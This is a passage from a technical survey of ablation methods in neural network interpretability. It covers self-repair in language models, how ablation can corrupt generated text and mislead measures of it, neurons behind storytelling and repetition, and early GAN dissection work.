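In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text when only one attention head is missing. They applied resample ablation to models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using up to a million tokens. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

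Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so the correct word scored higher after a head that had supported it was removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanistic explanation.

One source of repair is the rescaling effect of normalisation, which doesn't require any other head or neuron to change. If removing a head lowers the final divisor from $S$ to $S'$ and changes the head's direct effect by $\Delta DE$, the score changes by

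$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a score of 15, and removing it raises the ratio $S/S'$ to 1.02. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This drop is less than half of what the head contributed, even though every other component's output is unchanged.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They treat this as a rough figure because extreme values forced them to cap each token's percentage at 0 and 100. The replacement value matters here too. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. Zeroing another head, in the last layer where only the normalisation could respond, sometimes raised the score of a word that the head had supported.

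A second source of repair is the reduced opposition that McGrath and colleagues had seen in whole MLP blocks. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a score, and a later neuron that depends on the head adds $-0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the neuron's $-0.7x$, so the score falls by only $0.3x$ and the formula counts the other $0.7x$ as repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

They found that a few neurons could do much of the offsetting. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP block offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the selected tokens. But the neurons involved depended on the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

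Rushing and Nanda also describe a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. It proposes that each layer refines a running guess at the next word, so a later head may do a job that an earlier one has left undone. They note in support that the backup heads in the name-completion task also copy names in other text. But they also observe that heads for some basic tasks, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

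### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposed that self-repair does have a single explanation. On this account, later components always respond to the strength of an earlier component's signal, whether or not that component is ablated. Ablation only changes the signal's strength, and the apparent repair is mostly a weakening of the later components' existing opposition to the signal.

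The researchers tested this on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all tuned to follow instructions. They asked each model whether a factual statement was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. For a given neuron, let $m$ be the average of its values on the statement and its partner, and let $\Delta$ be the partner's value minus the statement's own. Setting the neuron to

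$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$

gives it a dose of $\lambda$. At a dose of +1 the neuron has its normal value, and at −1 it has its partner's. At 0 it sits halfway between them and gives no indication of which statement the model is judging.

Every replacement value corresponds to some dose, but ordinary ablations don't control which. If a neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of −2, a stronger signal of falsehood than the false statement itself produces. If the values are 5 and 4, zeroing gives a dose of −9. The dose scale measures the false information that Li and Janson call spoofing. Replacing the neuron's value with its average over a balanced set of statements gives a dose close to 0 overall, but the dose can be far from 0 for an individual pair.

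The researchers then looked for "core" neurons that reliably supported the correct answer on both true and false statements, and found one in Llama and two in each of the other models. Swapping these neurons to their partner values reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 53–57%. Swapping every component would reverse the answer and reduce the margin by 200%, so the core accounts for a little over a quarter of the effect of a complete swap. The paper overstates this share as more than half of the total effect.

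Next, they varied the core's dose and measured how 81 later "directions" responded. Most of these were single MLP neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or fixed combinations of units. At each dose, they swapped a direction's value for the one it had on the partner statement and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. This is the direction's contribution, $E_r$, which is negative if the direction opposes the right answer. It includes any effects on later layers, so it is a total effect rather than a direct one. For doses between −1 and +1, the proposed law is

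$E_r(\lambda) = own_r + \gamma_r \lambda$

Here $own_r$ is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma_r$ measures its response to the core. Directions with a positive $\gamma_r$ are relays, which pass the signal on, and those with a negative $\gamma_r$ are counterweights, which oppose it.

For one neuron in layer 31 of Mistral, $own_r$ is −0.39 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.40. According to the fitted line, the neuron lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 when the core is neutral and by almost nothing when the core's signal is reversed. Neutralising the core therefore recovers 0.40 through this neuron. The neuron still pushes the output away from the right answer, only less than before, but the change would look like repair.

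### Testing the linear law

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted the lines using doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +0.5 and −0.5. At these new doses, the median error was within 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model.

Directions responded more strongly when their incoming weights were better aligned with the core's outgoing weights, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Because these weights are fixed, the correlations give some independent evidence that the connection existed before the ablation. However, the alignment doesn't predict whether a direction is a relay or a counterweight.

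The figure of 68 overstates the evidence for a straight line, because the researchers selected those directions for having a slope, not for being linear. The new doses also lie between the old ones, where any smooth curve would fit fairly well. Joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The results still count against an abrupt switch, which would produce a step.

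Outside the range from −1 to +1, the response levels off, and 58 of the 68 directions soon stop following a straight line. The law therefore doesn't cover many ordinary ablations. In GPT-2 small, even mean ablation pushed one of the two core heads outside this range on 40% of prompts.

The experiment included only directions whose output weights strongly promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. These were likely to affect a true/false answer, so we can't infer from the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays how common counterweights are in the whole network. The experiment also measured only one token on one task, and the paper leaves open whether the law applies to generated text.

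The counterweights' share of the repair is also uncertain. In one comparison in the paper, they appear to restore 6–11% of the lost margin in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. In another, a single Gemma neuron appears to restore 17% on true statements and 25% on false ones.

A test on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small avoids the selection problem because earlier researchers had identified the relevant heads. The core consisted of two of the heads that copy the right name to the output. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest had a slope of −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next strongest. The strongest head was already known as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a word the model is about to predict if that word appeared earlier in the text.

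Another head had a curved response that seemed to contradict the law. When the researchers also controlled the copy-suppression head, the curve became nearly straight. Apparently, this other head had been responding to the core largely through the copy-suppression head. A simple response can therefore look complicated when it passes through a component that is free to change.

### How much repair is released opposition?

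The term "counterweight" also covers directions that support the right answer. One direction in Mistral, with an $own_r$ of +0.30 and a slope of −0.08, supports the right answer throughout the natural range, but more strongly when the core is weaker. It behaves much like an ordinary backup, even though it fits the law and has the slope of a counterweight.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small show a similar pattern. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing three heads that copy the right name lowered that name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight backup heads rose from +0.57 to +1.68. As a group, the backups already favoured the right name before the removal, so most of this rise can't come from heads that stopped opposing it. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs after the removal, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

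The paper's description of these backups as dormant is also not quite right, because their combined contribution was already positive and grew as the researchers removed more of the three original heads. Both papers can therefore be partly right. Backup heads may respond roughly in proportion to the missing signal, as the dose law predicts, while adding new support for the answer rather than just opposing it less.

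In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of repair separately. They zeroed heads that retrieve the right name and divided the resulting repair into weaker copy suppression, changes in all other heads and MLP blocks, and normalisation. When they zeroed ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the repair totalled 0.97. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32, the other components 0.51 and normalisation about 0.14.

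Released opposition may account for more than the 0.32, because the 0.51 is a net figure that could include MLP neurons opposing the answer less. Even so, the result shows that copy suppression alone can't explain the repair. Normalisation also remains part of the explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5% of the responses it checked to normalisation, but those responses came from swapping values. Deletion usually shortens the residual stream, whereas swapping may not. The researchers still recommend controlling for normalisation in studies of deletion.

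The balance also varies with model size. Gupta and colleagues removed similar contributions from six Pythia models. They then repeated the ablation with the main backup heads held at their original outputs, and finally with the copy-suppression heads held as well. The table shows how far the right name's lead fell in four of the models. A negative number means the lead grew.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with all heads free to respond | Loss with backups held | Loss with backups and copy suppression held |
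|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models, most of the protection came from copy suppression becoming weaker. In the two larger ones, holding the backups fixed made more difference. The smaller models had more copy suppression to lose. It was equivalent to about 25% of the right name's lead in Pythia-410M, compared with about 5% in Pythia-12B.

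The dose law therefore explains part of self-repair. It convincingly explains copy suppression and the behaviour of neurons that oppose a signal in proportion to its strength. It may also describe how backups respond within the natural range, but they still work by adding support rather than reducing opposition. Nor does the law replace normalisation as an explanation when a researcher deletes a component.

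### Why a small effect doesn't mean a component was idle

In the first row of the table, the heads removed from Pythia-410M had been contributing 0.80 to the right name's lead, and the lead fell by almost that much when the other heads couldn't respond. When they could, the lead slightly improved, so the removed heads would seem useless or even harmful to a researcher who measured only the total effect.

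Self-repair can also hide milder damage that leaves heads running. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54.

Rushing and Nanda think ablation can still find most of the important components, because a few matter so much more than the rest that partial repair won't hide them. Ablation is less reliable for borderline cases. If the rest of the network compensates for one head but not another, their ranking may depend more on that compensation than on what the heads do in the intact model.

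Scores from the intact model can't always reveal those backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone. As with the OR gate, only removing the main component can tell the two apart. In GPT-2 small, removing the three original heads and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

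When an ablation has little effect, a researcher can check the component's direct effect and then repeat the ablation with later components held at their original values. If the behaviour now fails, the component was probably contributing to it, and the rest of the network had been compensating. This check can also mislead, because it combines original values with a damaged state that would normally have changed them. In Pythia-2.8B, holding both groups of heads raised the loss to 1.77, about twice what the removed heads had contributed directly. Some of the extra loss may come from this unnatural combination rather than from losing what the removed heads do.

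## Evidence from generated text: separating a lost behaviour from damaged output

Self-repair can make an important component look useless. When researchers judge a behaviour by the text a model writes, they can also mistake an unrelated component for an important one, because removing it may make the model write gibberish, which gets a low score for almost any behaviour.

A crude detector can also classify gibberish as a success. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) therefore counts an intervention as having changed a behaviour only if the text also passes a coherence check. It uses a different check for Chinese, which has no spaces between words.

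### How one bad token spreads

Small risks add up over a long answer, because a model reads its own mistakes as it writes. If every token has the same chance $p$ of sending an answer permanently off course, an answer of $n$ tokens survives with probability

$(1-p)^n$

If $p$ is 0.1%, 74% of 300-token answers survive. If $p$ is 1%, only 5% do.

The formula assumes that the risk at each token is independent of the prompt and of what the model has already written, but it probably depends on both. If half of the prompts had no risk and the other half had a 2% risk per token, the average would still be 1%, but about 50% of the answers would survive instead of 5%. A model may also correct a mistake a few words later, or the mistake may make further ones more likely.

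Repetition is a clear case of a mistake that makes itself more likely to continue. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the model fell into a repeating cycle 82% of the time. With each cycle, it assigned a higher probability to the tokens that continued the cycle. The model was intact, so a researcher who finds loops after an ablation needs to know how often the model looped before.

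Perplexity doesn't measure this feedback. In a perplexity test the model reads a fixed text, so a bad prediction at one token never becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose an ablation moves 1% of the right token's probability at every step to tokens that would derail the text. Perplexity rises by about 1% (a factor of 1/0.99). If the model generated text by sampling and had a 1% chance of derailing at each step, 95% of its 300-token answers would fail.

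### What measures of text quality miss

Researchers can check generated text for damage in several ways, but each has a blind spot.

| Measure | What it records | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 4-gram repetition | Share of four-word sequences that have already occurred in the same text | Word salad, which rarely repeats itself |
| Self-BLEU | Overlap between each output and the model's other outputs | A different loop for every prompt |
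| Perplexity | Uncertainty about the next token in a fixed text | Errors that build on the model's own words |
| Answer-format failures | Share of outputs without a readable answer | Guesses in the right format |
| Judged coherence | A rating from a person or another model | Fluent text with false content |

The formula for 4-gram repetition is

$1 - \frac{\text{distinct 4-grams}}{\text{all 4-grams}}$

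For example, "the cat sat on" written three times in a row contains nine 4-grams, but only four are distinct. It scores 1 − 4/9, or 0.56.

A low repetition score doesn't guarantee coherent text. In *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026), one method of pruning nine of the 40 layers in Phi-4-reasoning-plus made every answer to a set of science questions run to the length limit. The check for strong repetition flagged none of them, because they consisted of incoherent fragments.

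Repetition can fall as the damage gets worse. *ShortOPD* (2026) removed a model's layers progressively, starting with those of low Block Influence. Repetition rose steadily as the first 12 layers were removed. After about 13, it dropped sharply because the model could no longer keep a phrase intact long enough to repeat it. With at least 35 layers removed, the model repeated single tokens and the repetition score reached 100%.

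A high repetition score does not always mean failure. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) measured repetition in correct answers to mathematics competition problems. In the intact GLM-4.7-Flash, 64.8% of these answers contained some eight-word sequence at least three times, and pruning 19% of the layers raised this to 88.8%. Mathematical working often restates the same expression, so a strict repetition filter could discard correct answers.

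Self-BLEU measures how similar a model's outputs are to one another. It adapts BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the word sequences a text shares with reference texts, by comparing each output with the others. Shrestha and colleagues used it alongside 4-gram repetition in their study of layer removal. It can reveal a model that gives nearly the same reply to every prompt, but an undamaged model will also score high if the task calls for fixed wording.

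*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used answer format as its main check for damaged output. After the researchers ablated neurons linked to particular cultures, the models usually still answered in the multiple-choice format but chose wrong, plausible options. Ablating random neurons changed little. The paper concludes that the ablation selectively damaged cultural knowledge. The intact format is evidence against a general collapse. The plausibility of the wrong answers is weaker evidence, because the wrong options in a multiple-choice test are usually plausible and a model that was guessing would pick them too.

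Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how an answer failed. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) compared two ways of making four reasoning models sparser by half. Under an older method called TEAL, 96% to 99% of answers to MATH-500 problems had a repetition score of at least 0.8, compared with 2% to 7% under the paper's own method. With TEAL, the models had mostly stopped producing solutions.

A judge can recognise both loops and word salad, but the rating depends on the question asked. If a researcher asks how much a passage resembles a story, a recipe and a page of gibberish should both get a low rating.

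### Zero accuracy at nearly normal perplexity

Removing the keystone neurons described by Ji and colleagues can greatly reduce accuracy while raising perplexity only modestly. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, which has 126 of these neurons. MGSM is a set of school maths problems in several languages, and EvalPlus tests programming.

| Neurons zeroed | MMLU | MATH-500 | MGSM | EvalPlus | Perplexity on web text |
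|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 66.9% | 15.74 |
| Keystone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19.53 |
| Random | 82.4% | 63.8% | 85.6% | 65.1% | 17.15 |

A perplexity of 19.53 means that the probability of the right token fell by about 19% on average. If all the lost probability had gone to tokens that ruin an answer, and the model sampled its words, only 12% of answers would still have been intact after ten tokens. Most of it probably went to harmless alternatives, but even a very small share going to harmful tokens can ruin a long answer.

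Zeroing the neurons with large weights in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced a similar gap, ruining the model's MATH-500 score but raising perplexity only from 12.4 to 14.6. But some of the paper's perplexities look unreliable. Zeroing random neurons in Qwen2.5-0.5B apparently lowered perplexity from 31.9 to 21.2, and it is hard to see how removing a few dozen neurons could improve a model so much. The exact size of any one gap is therefore uncertain.

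The random ablation in Qwen3-8B lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 30 points but barely lowered its scores elsewhere. The model had not lost its arithmetic, since it solved slightly more of the MGSM problems than before. MATH-500 problems are harder and need longer solutions, which give small errors more chances to accumulate. A researcher who had tested only MATH-500 might have wrongly concluded that the ablated neurons were specific to mathematics.

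Results from other models fit this explanation. Random ablation lowered the MATH-500 score from 94.6% to 58.0% in Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 81.6% to 58.6% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, both of which write long chains of reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B-IT, which answer more briefly, random ablation changed the score by a point or less. The two groups also differed in their initial scores and in how many neurons the researchers removed, so comparing short and long solutions from the same model would be a cleaner test.

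Lost knowledge alone doesn't explain the MMLU score of 0%. Each question has four options, so a model that had forgotten everything but still named a letter would score about 25%. On just 100 questions, the chance of guessing wrong every time is 0.75^100, or about three in ten trillion. Either the ablated model somehow avoided the right answers, or the scoring program couldn't find an answer in its text.

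Unreadable answers are much more likely. Ji and colleagues found the neurons using MMLU prompts that instruct the model to think briefly if needed, then give its answer on a single line with fixed wording. If the test used the same prompts, a model that never wrote this line would score 0% even if it could still pick the right answers. The paper shows no text from the ablated models, so we can't check this directly.

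The random ablations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct provide indirect evidence. As Ji and colleagues removed more neurons, the MMLU score fell below 25% in stages.

| Random neurons zeroed | MMLU score | Largest share of readable answers, if readable ones are at least as good as guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 14,272 | 49.7% | 100% |
| 43,136 | 21.4% | 86% |
| 71,936 | 18.6% | 74% |
| 100,800 | 4.4% | 18% |
| 144,064 | 0% | 0% |

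The last column is the score divided by 25%. It suggests that the model gradually stopped giving answers that the program could read, which would also explain scores of zero in the other tests.

Ji and colleagues call the result a complete collapse of capability. The scores show that the model could no longer use its abilities to write an answer, but not that its knowledge was gone. The researchers could check whether the knowledge remained by presenting each question and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters, much as Shrestha and colleagues compared digits to test arithmetic. If the right letter usually had the highest probability, the ablation would have damaged the model's ability to write answers more than its knowledge.

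### Removing a model's storytelling components

If a model stopped telling stories but still wrote fluently, that would be better evidence of a lost behaviour. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked for the components behind storytelling in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much a text resembles a story by averaging three ratings from 1 to 5, for agency (whether the text follows a character), event sequencing (whether one thing leads to another) and world building (whether the reader can imagine being there).

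To select components, they had three language models rate 13,530 short texts, ranging from fairy tales and memoirs to legal contracts. They kept every component whose average activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the ratings. This gave 2,534 MLP neurons in GPT-2 small, 3,470 in Gemma and 4,157 in Llama, between 0.9% and 6.9% of each model's total. They selected attention heads and sparse autoencoder features in the same way.

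For each targeted ablation, the researchers also ablated ten random sets of the same size. They left the first token untouched to protect its attention sink, which makes the kind of collapse caused by erasing massive activations less likely. But they drew the random sets from the whole model, so these didn't match the targeted sets in how the components were spread across layers or how active they were.

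The first test used 394 passages that people had rated and that had played no part in the selection. Removing the neurons increased the prediction loss most on the passages that most resembled stories, as expected if the neurons matter for stories in particular. The correlation between the increase in loss and the rating was 0.84 in GPT-2 small and 0.65 in the other two models. For random neurons, it was between −0.04 and 0.02. The models generated no text in this test, so loops can't explain the result.

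The neurons might still track a simpler property that stories tend to share. The automatic descriptions of the selected autoencoder features include "punctuation and sentence endings", and stories may just have more short sentences than legal contracts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the features mix narrative structure with surface patterns of language.

They then generated text with Gemma and Llama, but left out GPT-2 small because it couldn't reliably produce coherent text. The 900 prompts came in pairs such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher". Two other language models rated the text. The table shows how far the average of the three ratings fell across all 900 prompts.

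| Components ablated | Gemma, chosen | Gemma, random | Llama, chosen | Llama, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| MLP neurons | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Autoencoder features | 1.51 | 0.39 | 1.25 | 0.07 |

Some of the ablated texts look as we would expect if the model had lost a behaviour. Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact Llama model described a rider who swerved to avoid a car and hit a pothole. With the features for agency removed, it wrote that repairing a bicycle takes patience and that the first step is to identify the problem. This is a sensible explanation, but it has no character or plot.

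Other texts are simply broken. When the researchers removed the same features and asked for a story about metamorphosis, the model kept repeating that transformation is a process of change. The judges gave this text the lowest rating on all three scales, but they might have given any other repetitive text the same ratings.

Liu and colleagues counted an output as degenerate if it had no more than two words or a 4-gram repetition of at least 0.6.

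| Condition | Degenerate outputs, Gemma | Degenerate outputs, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Random features ablated (median of ten sets) | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Chosen features ablated | 12.7% | 14.1% |

Ablating features damaged the text as well as making it less like a story. Ablating neurons or attention heads did not raise the rate of degenerate outputs above the intact model's. The neurons' effect on storytelling is less than half as large as the features' effect, but an increase in loops or near-empty replies can't explain it.

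Even for the features, degenerate outputs can account for only part of the effect. A rating can fall by at most four points, from 5 to 1. If every degenerate output had fallen that far, the average would have dropped by 0.51 in Gemma and 0.56 in Llama, but the actual drops were 1.51 and 1.25. At least half of the decline in each model must therefore come from texts the researchers did not count as degenerate.

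The ablation of features probably did more than make Gemma write explanations instead of stories. The intact model's stories had an average rating of 3.36 and its explanations 2.06, so a simple switch to explanations should have kept the average near 2. After the ablation, the average over both kinds of prompt fell to about 1.2. The ablation may also have removed the narrative touches from Gemma's explanations, or made many of the texts too poor to earn even an explanation's usual rating. Asking the judges to rate each text as an explanation too could help to settle this, because a model that had lost only its storytelling should still do well.

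Tests without generated text give some further support. Liu and colleagues had the models choose between two endings for a short story by comparing the endings' probabilities. Removing the features lowered Gemma's score by 9.1 points more than removing random features did, and Llama's by 6.4 points more. On a set of science questions, removing the features lowered neither model's score more than removing random ones did. Removing the neurons made much less difference to story endings, with an extra loss of 1.3 points in Gemma and a gain of 0.3 in Llama. The neurons seem to affect how these models write more than whether they can recognise a sensible ending.

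### What decoding and exclusions may hide

Liu and colleagues generated all of these texts with contrastive search, a decoding method that discourages repetition, to reduce the number of broken outputs. At each step, the method considers the most probable tokens, four in this study. It favours tokens with higher probability and penalises those whose internal vectors closely resemble that of an earlier token.

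The degeneration rates were therefore measured with the repetition penalty applied. Both the ablated and the intact models might have looped far more often under greedy decoding, so these rates are hard to compare with those from other studies. The penalty may also replace repetition with another kind of damage. If the most likely token would continue a loop, the method can pick a stranger one, which lowers the repetition score without improving the text. Some of the ablated Llama stories contain stray punctuation, such as "a! river", which may be a sign of this.

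Ablation also changes the internal vectors that the penalty depends on, so the same settings may restrain repetition more strongly in one version of the model than in another. Repeating the experiment with both ordinary sampling and greedy decoding would show how much the results depend on the decoding method.

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis without the broken text to check whether it had caused the fall in ratings. They dropped every prompt whose output was degenerate before or after the ablation, which left 770 of the 900 prompts for Gemma and 713 for Llama. No rating changed by more than 0.11 points. They also tried three thresholds for repetition, this time dropping a prompt if any of the ten random ablations had broken its output.

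| Outputs excluded | Gemma: prompts left | Fall, chosen features | Fall, random features | Llama: prompts left | Fall, chosen features | Fall, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 1.51 | 0.39 | 900 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| Repetition of 0.8 or more | 736 | 1.56 | 0.40 | 716 | 1.30 | 0.09 |
| Repetition of 0.6 or more | 409 | 1.65 | 0.39 | 496 | 1.33 | 0.09 |
| Repetition of 0.4 or more | 137 | 1.78 | 0.38 | 305 | 1.30 | 0.10 |

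Whatever the threshold, the chosen features mattered far more than the random ones.

Excluding outputs can bias such a comparison, because the ablation affects which prompts remain. If an ablation turns 50 of 100 stories into loops and leaves the other 50 unchanged, excluding the loops makes it appear to have had no effect. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* describes a real case in which the remaining outputs were misleading. After the researchers pruned half the layers from two models, the few answers that ended normally had little repetition, but nearly all were wrong in one model and all were wrong in the other.

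The bias can also exaggerate an effect. In Gemma, the fall in ratings grew from 1.51 to 1.78 as the filter became stricter. If explanations repeat themselves more often than stories do, a strict filter will leave mostly prompts for stories, whose ratings have further to fall. The paper doesn't break down the remaining prompts by type, so this is only a possibility. The bias doesn't affect the earlier calculation of how much degenerate outputs could explain, which used all 900 prompts.

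A researcher could avoid excluding anything by matching the controls on damage. The random sets could be enlarged until removing them produced as many degenerate outputs as removing the chosen features did, and the ratings could then be compared. If removing the chosen features still lowered the ratings more, degenerate outputs would be unlikely to explain the difference.

### When repetition is the behaviour under study

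Loops are usually a sign of damage, but some researchers have looked for the neurons that produce them. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four language models with about two to three billion parameters. They counted a text as repetitive if the same ten-token sequence occurred three times, at equal intervals, within 100 tokens. They scored each MLP neuron by its average activation over the first 30 tokens of repetition minus its average over the 30 tokens before.

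A neuron could score highly because it responds to repetition or because it helps cause repetition. To find out which, Hiraoka and Inui took 100 new texts that ended in loops and zeroed the highest-scoring neurons from the point where each loop began. The number of repetitive texts fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Zeroing random neurons reduced it by less. In one text, Gemma-2B listed the parts of a house and then kept repeating "The driveway?". With 600 repetition neurons zeroed, it continued with ordinary sentences about what people like and dislike about their homes.

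This is better evidence than a fall in the repetition score alone, which could mean the text had become gibberish. Zeroing the neurons also raised perplexity only moderately in the three English models, though more than zeroing random neurons did.

The reverse experiment had a less specific effect. Hiraoka and Inui added 1 to the activations of the repetition neurons while the models were writing normal text, and many of the texts became repetitive. But adding 1 to random neurons also produced many repetitive texts, though fewer. The researchers suggest that unstable internal states can also cause repetition. With 500 repetition neurons activated, Gemma-2B's perplexity rose above 100, so general damage may also account for some of its loops.

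In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested what else repetition neurons do by giving Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asking it to classify a new sequence, for instance by whether its letters repeat as in "XHXH". Zeroing 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers reduced loops by up to 40%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on patterned sequences by 38 to 68 percentage points. Zeroing 250 in the middle layers also reduced loops, but lowered that accuracy by only 1.5 to 7 points.

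The late neurons therefore seem to help the model use patterns in its input, and loops may be a side effect of this ability. Translation results for Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with this. Removing the late neurons lowered its scores for translating into English without examples by between 6 and 12 points, while removing the middle ones lowered them by less than one point. Two other models showed no comparable loss, so the late neurons may matter more in Llama-3.1-8B than in other models.

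Removing the late neurons also made the model better at labelling sequences that had no pattern. Doan and colleagues attribute this to a weaker bias towards seeing repetition. This improvement alone doesn't show that the model got better at telling the two kinds of sequence apart, because a model that always answered "no pattern" would label every sequence without a pattern correctly and mislabel all the others.

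Doan and colleagues also ablated induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and help copy what came next. Removing the top 3% of these heads sharply reduced loops. However, removing random heads also reduced loops somewhat, and removing a larger share of the induction heads brought them back. They conclude that many heads contribute to repetition but only a small subset is truly responsible.

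Damage to the text could produce the same results. Removing random heads might garble the text enough that no ten-token phrase recurs exactly, and removing many more might leave the model able to produce only trivial loops. *ShortOPD* reports a similar fall and return as layers are removed. This explanation is plausible because Doan and colleagues saw broken outputs in the classification task after ablating several induction heads. Rating the coherence of the texts that stopped looping would help to test it.

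Even identical loops can have different causes. Mahaut and Franzon compared loops that Pythia-1.4B produced after ordinary text with loops that they induced by showing it a phrase twice. They chose the prompts so that the model repeated the same phrases in both cases. The model was confident from the start in the loops that followed ordinary text, but became confident only gradually in the induced loops. The attention heads that favoured the repeated tokens also partly differed. Loops that appear after an ablation may therefore not depend on the neurons that sustain loops in the intact model.

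Repetition neurons could still be useful for testing other ablations. If a model starts looping after a researcher removes its supposed arithmetic neurons, the researcher could also zero the repetition neurons in its middle layers. If the loops stopped and correct answers returned, the earlier failures would have come from the looping rather than from lost arithmetic. If the model wrote fluently but still got the sums wrong, the case for lost arithmetic would be stronger.

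## Ablation in image generators

If an image generator stops drawing trees after ablation, it may have lost its means of drawing them, or its images may have become too distorted to contain anything recognisable. Researchers face the same question when they ablate text models. The two main kinds of image generator work differently, and "unit" and "neuron" mean different things in each.

Engineers build a generative adversarial network (GAN) by training two networks against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator classifies images as real or generated. The generator improves by making images the discriminator misclassifies. The generator produces the whole image in one pass, starting from a coarse grid and refining it layer by layer. Each layer outputs hundreds of grids of numbers, called feature maps. A unit is one feature map, so zeroing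 it removes a value at every location in the image.

A diffusion model starts from random noise. Its network predicts the noise in the image, subtracts part of it and repeats, often for 50 steps. In Stable Diffusion, the model used in most of the studies below, a text encoder called CLIP turns the prompt into a set of vectors, the text embedding. Cross-attention layers then feed the embedding into the network by letting each position in the image attend to the tokens of the prompt. A "value layer" produces the information that they pass on by multiplying the embedding by a weight matrix. In the studies of memorised images, a neuron is usually one output of a value layer.

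### Switching off trees and switching on doors

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied GANs that generate images of churches, bedrooms, conference rooms and other scenes. To find units linked to an object, they used a separate segmentation network to label the pixels of generated images. They enlarged each unit's activation map to the size of the image, marked where the activity passed a threshold, and measured how much the marked area overlapped the object using Jaccard similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with a score of 0.34, although the tables varied in colour, shape and viewpoint.

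A unit can match tables without helping to draw them, so the researchers also forced units on and off. They defined the causal effect of a set of units on an object $c$ as

$\delta = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{on})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{off})]$

where $s_c$ measures how much of the image the segmentation network labels as $c$. "Off" means zero, and "on" means the average activation where the object is present. They used gradient descent to find the units with the largest effect and usually kept 20 of the 512 in a layer.

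In the church generator, the trees shrank and disappeared as Bau and colleagues zeroed more tree units, while the buildings remained. Their evidence that the buildings remained is a set of example images, which is weaker than a count over many images would be.

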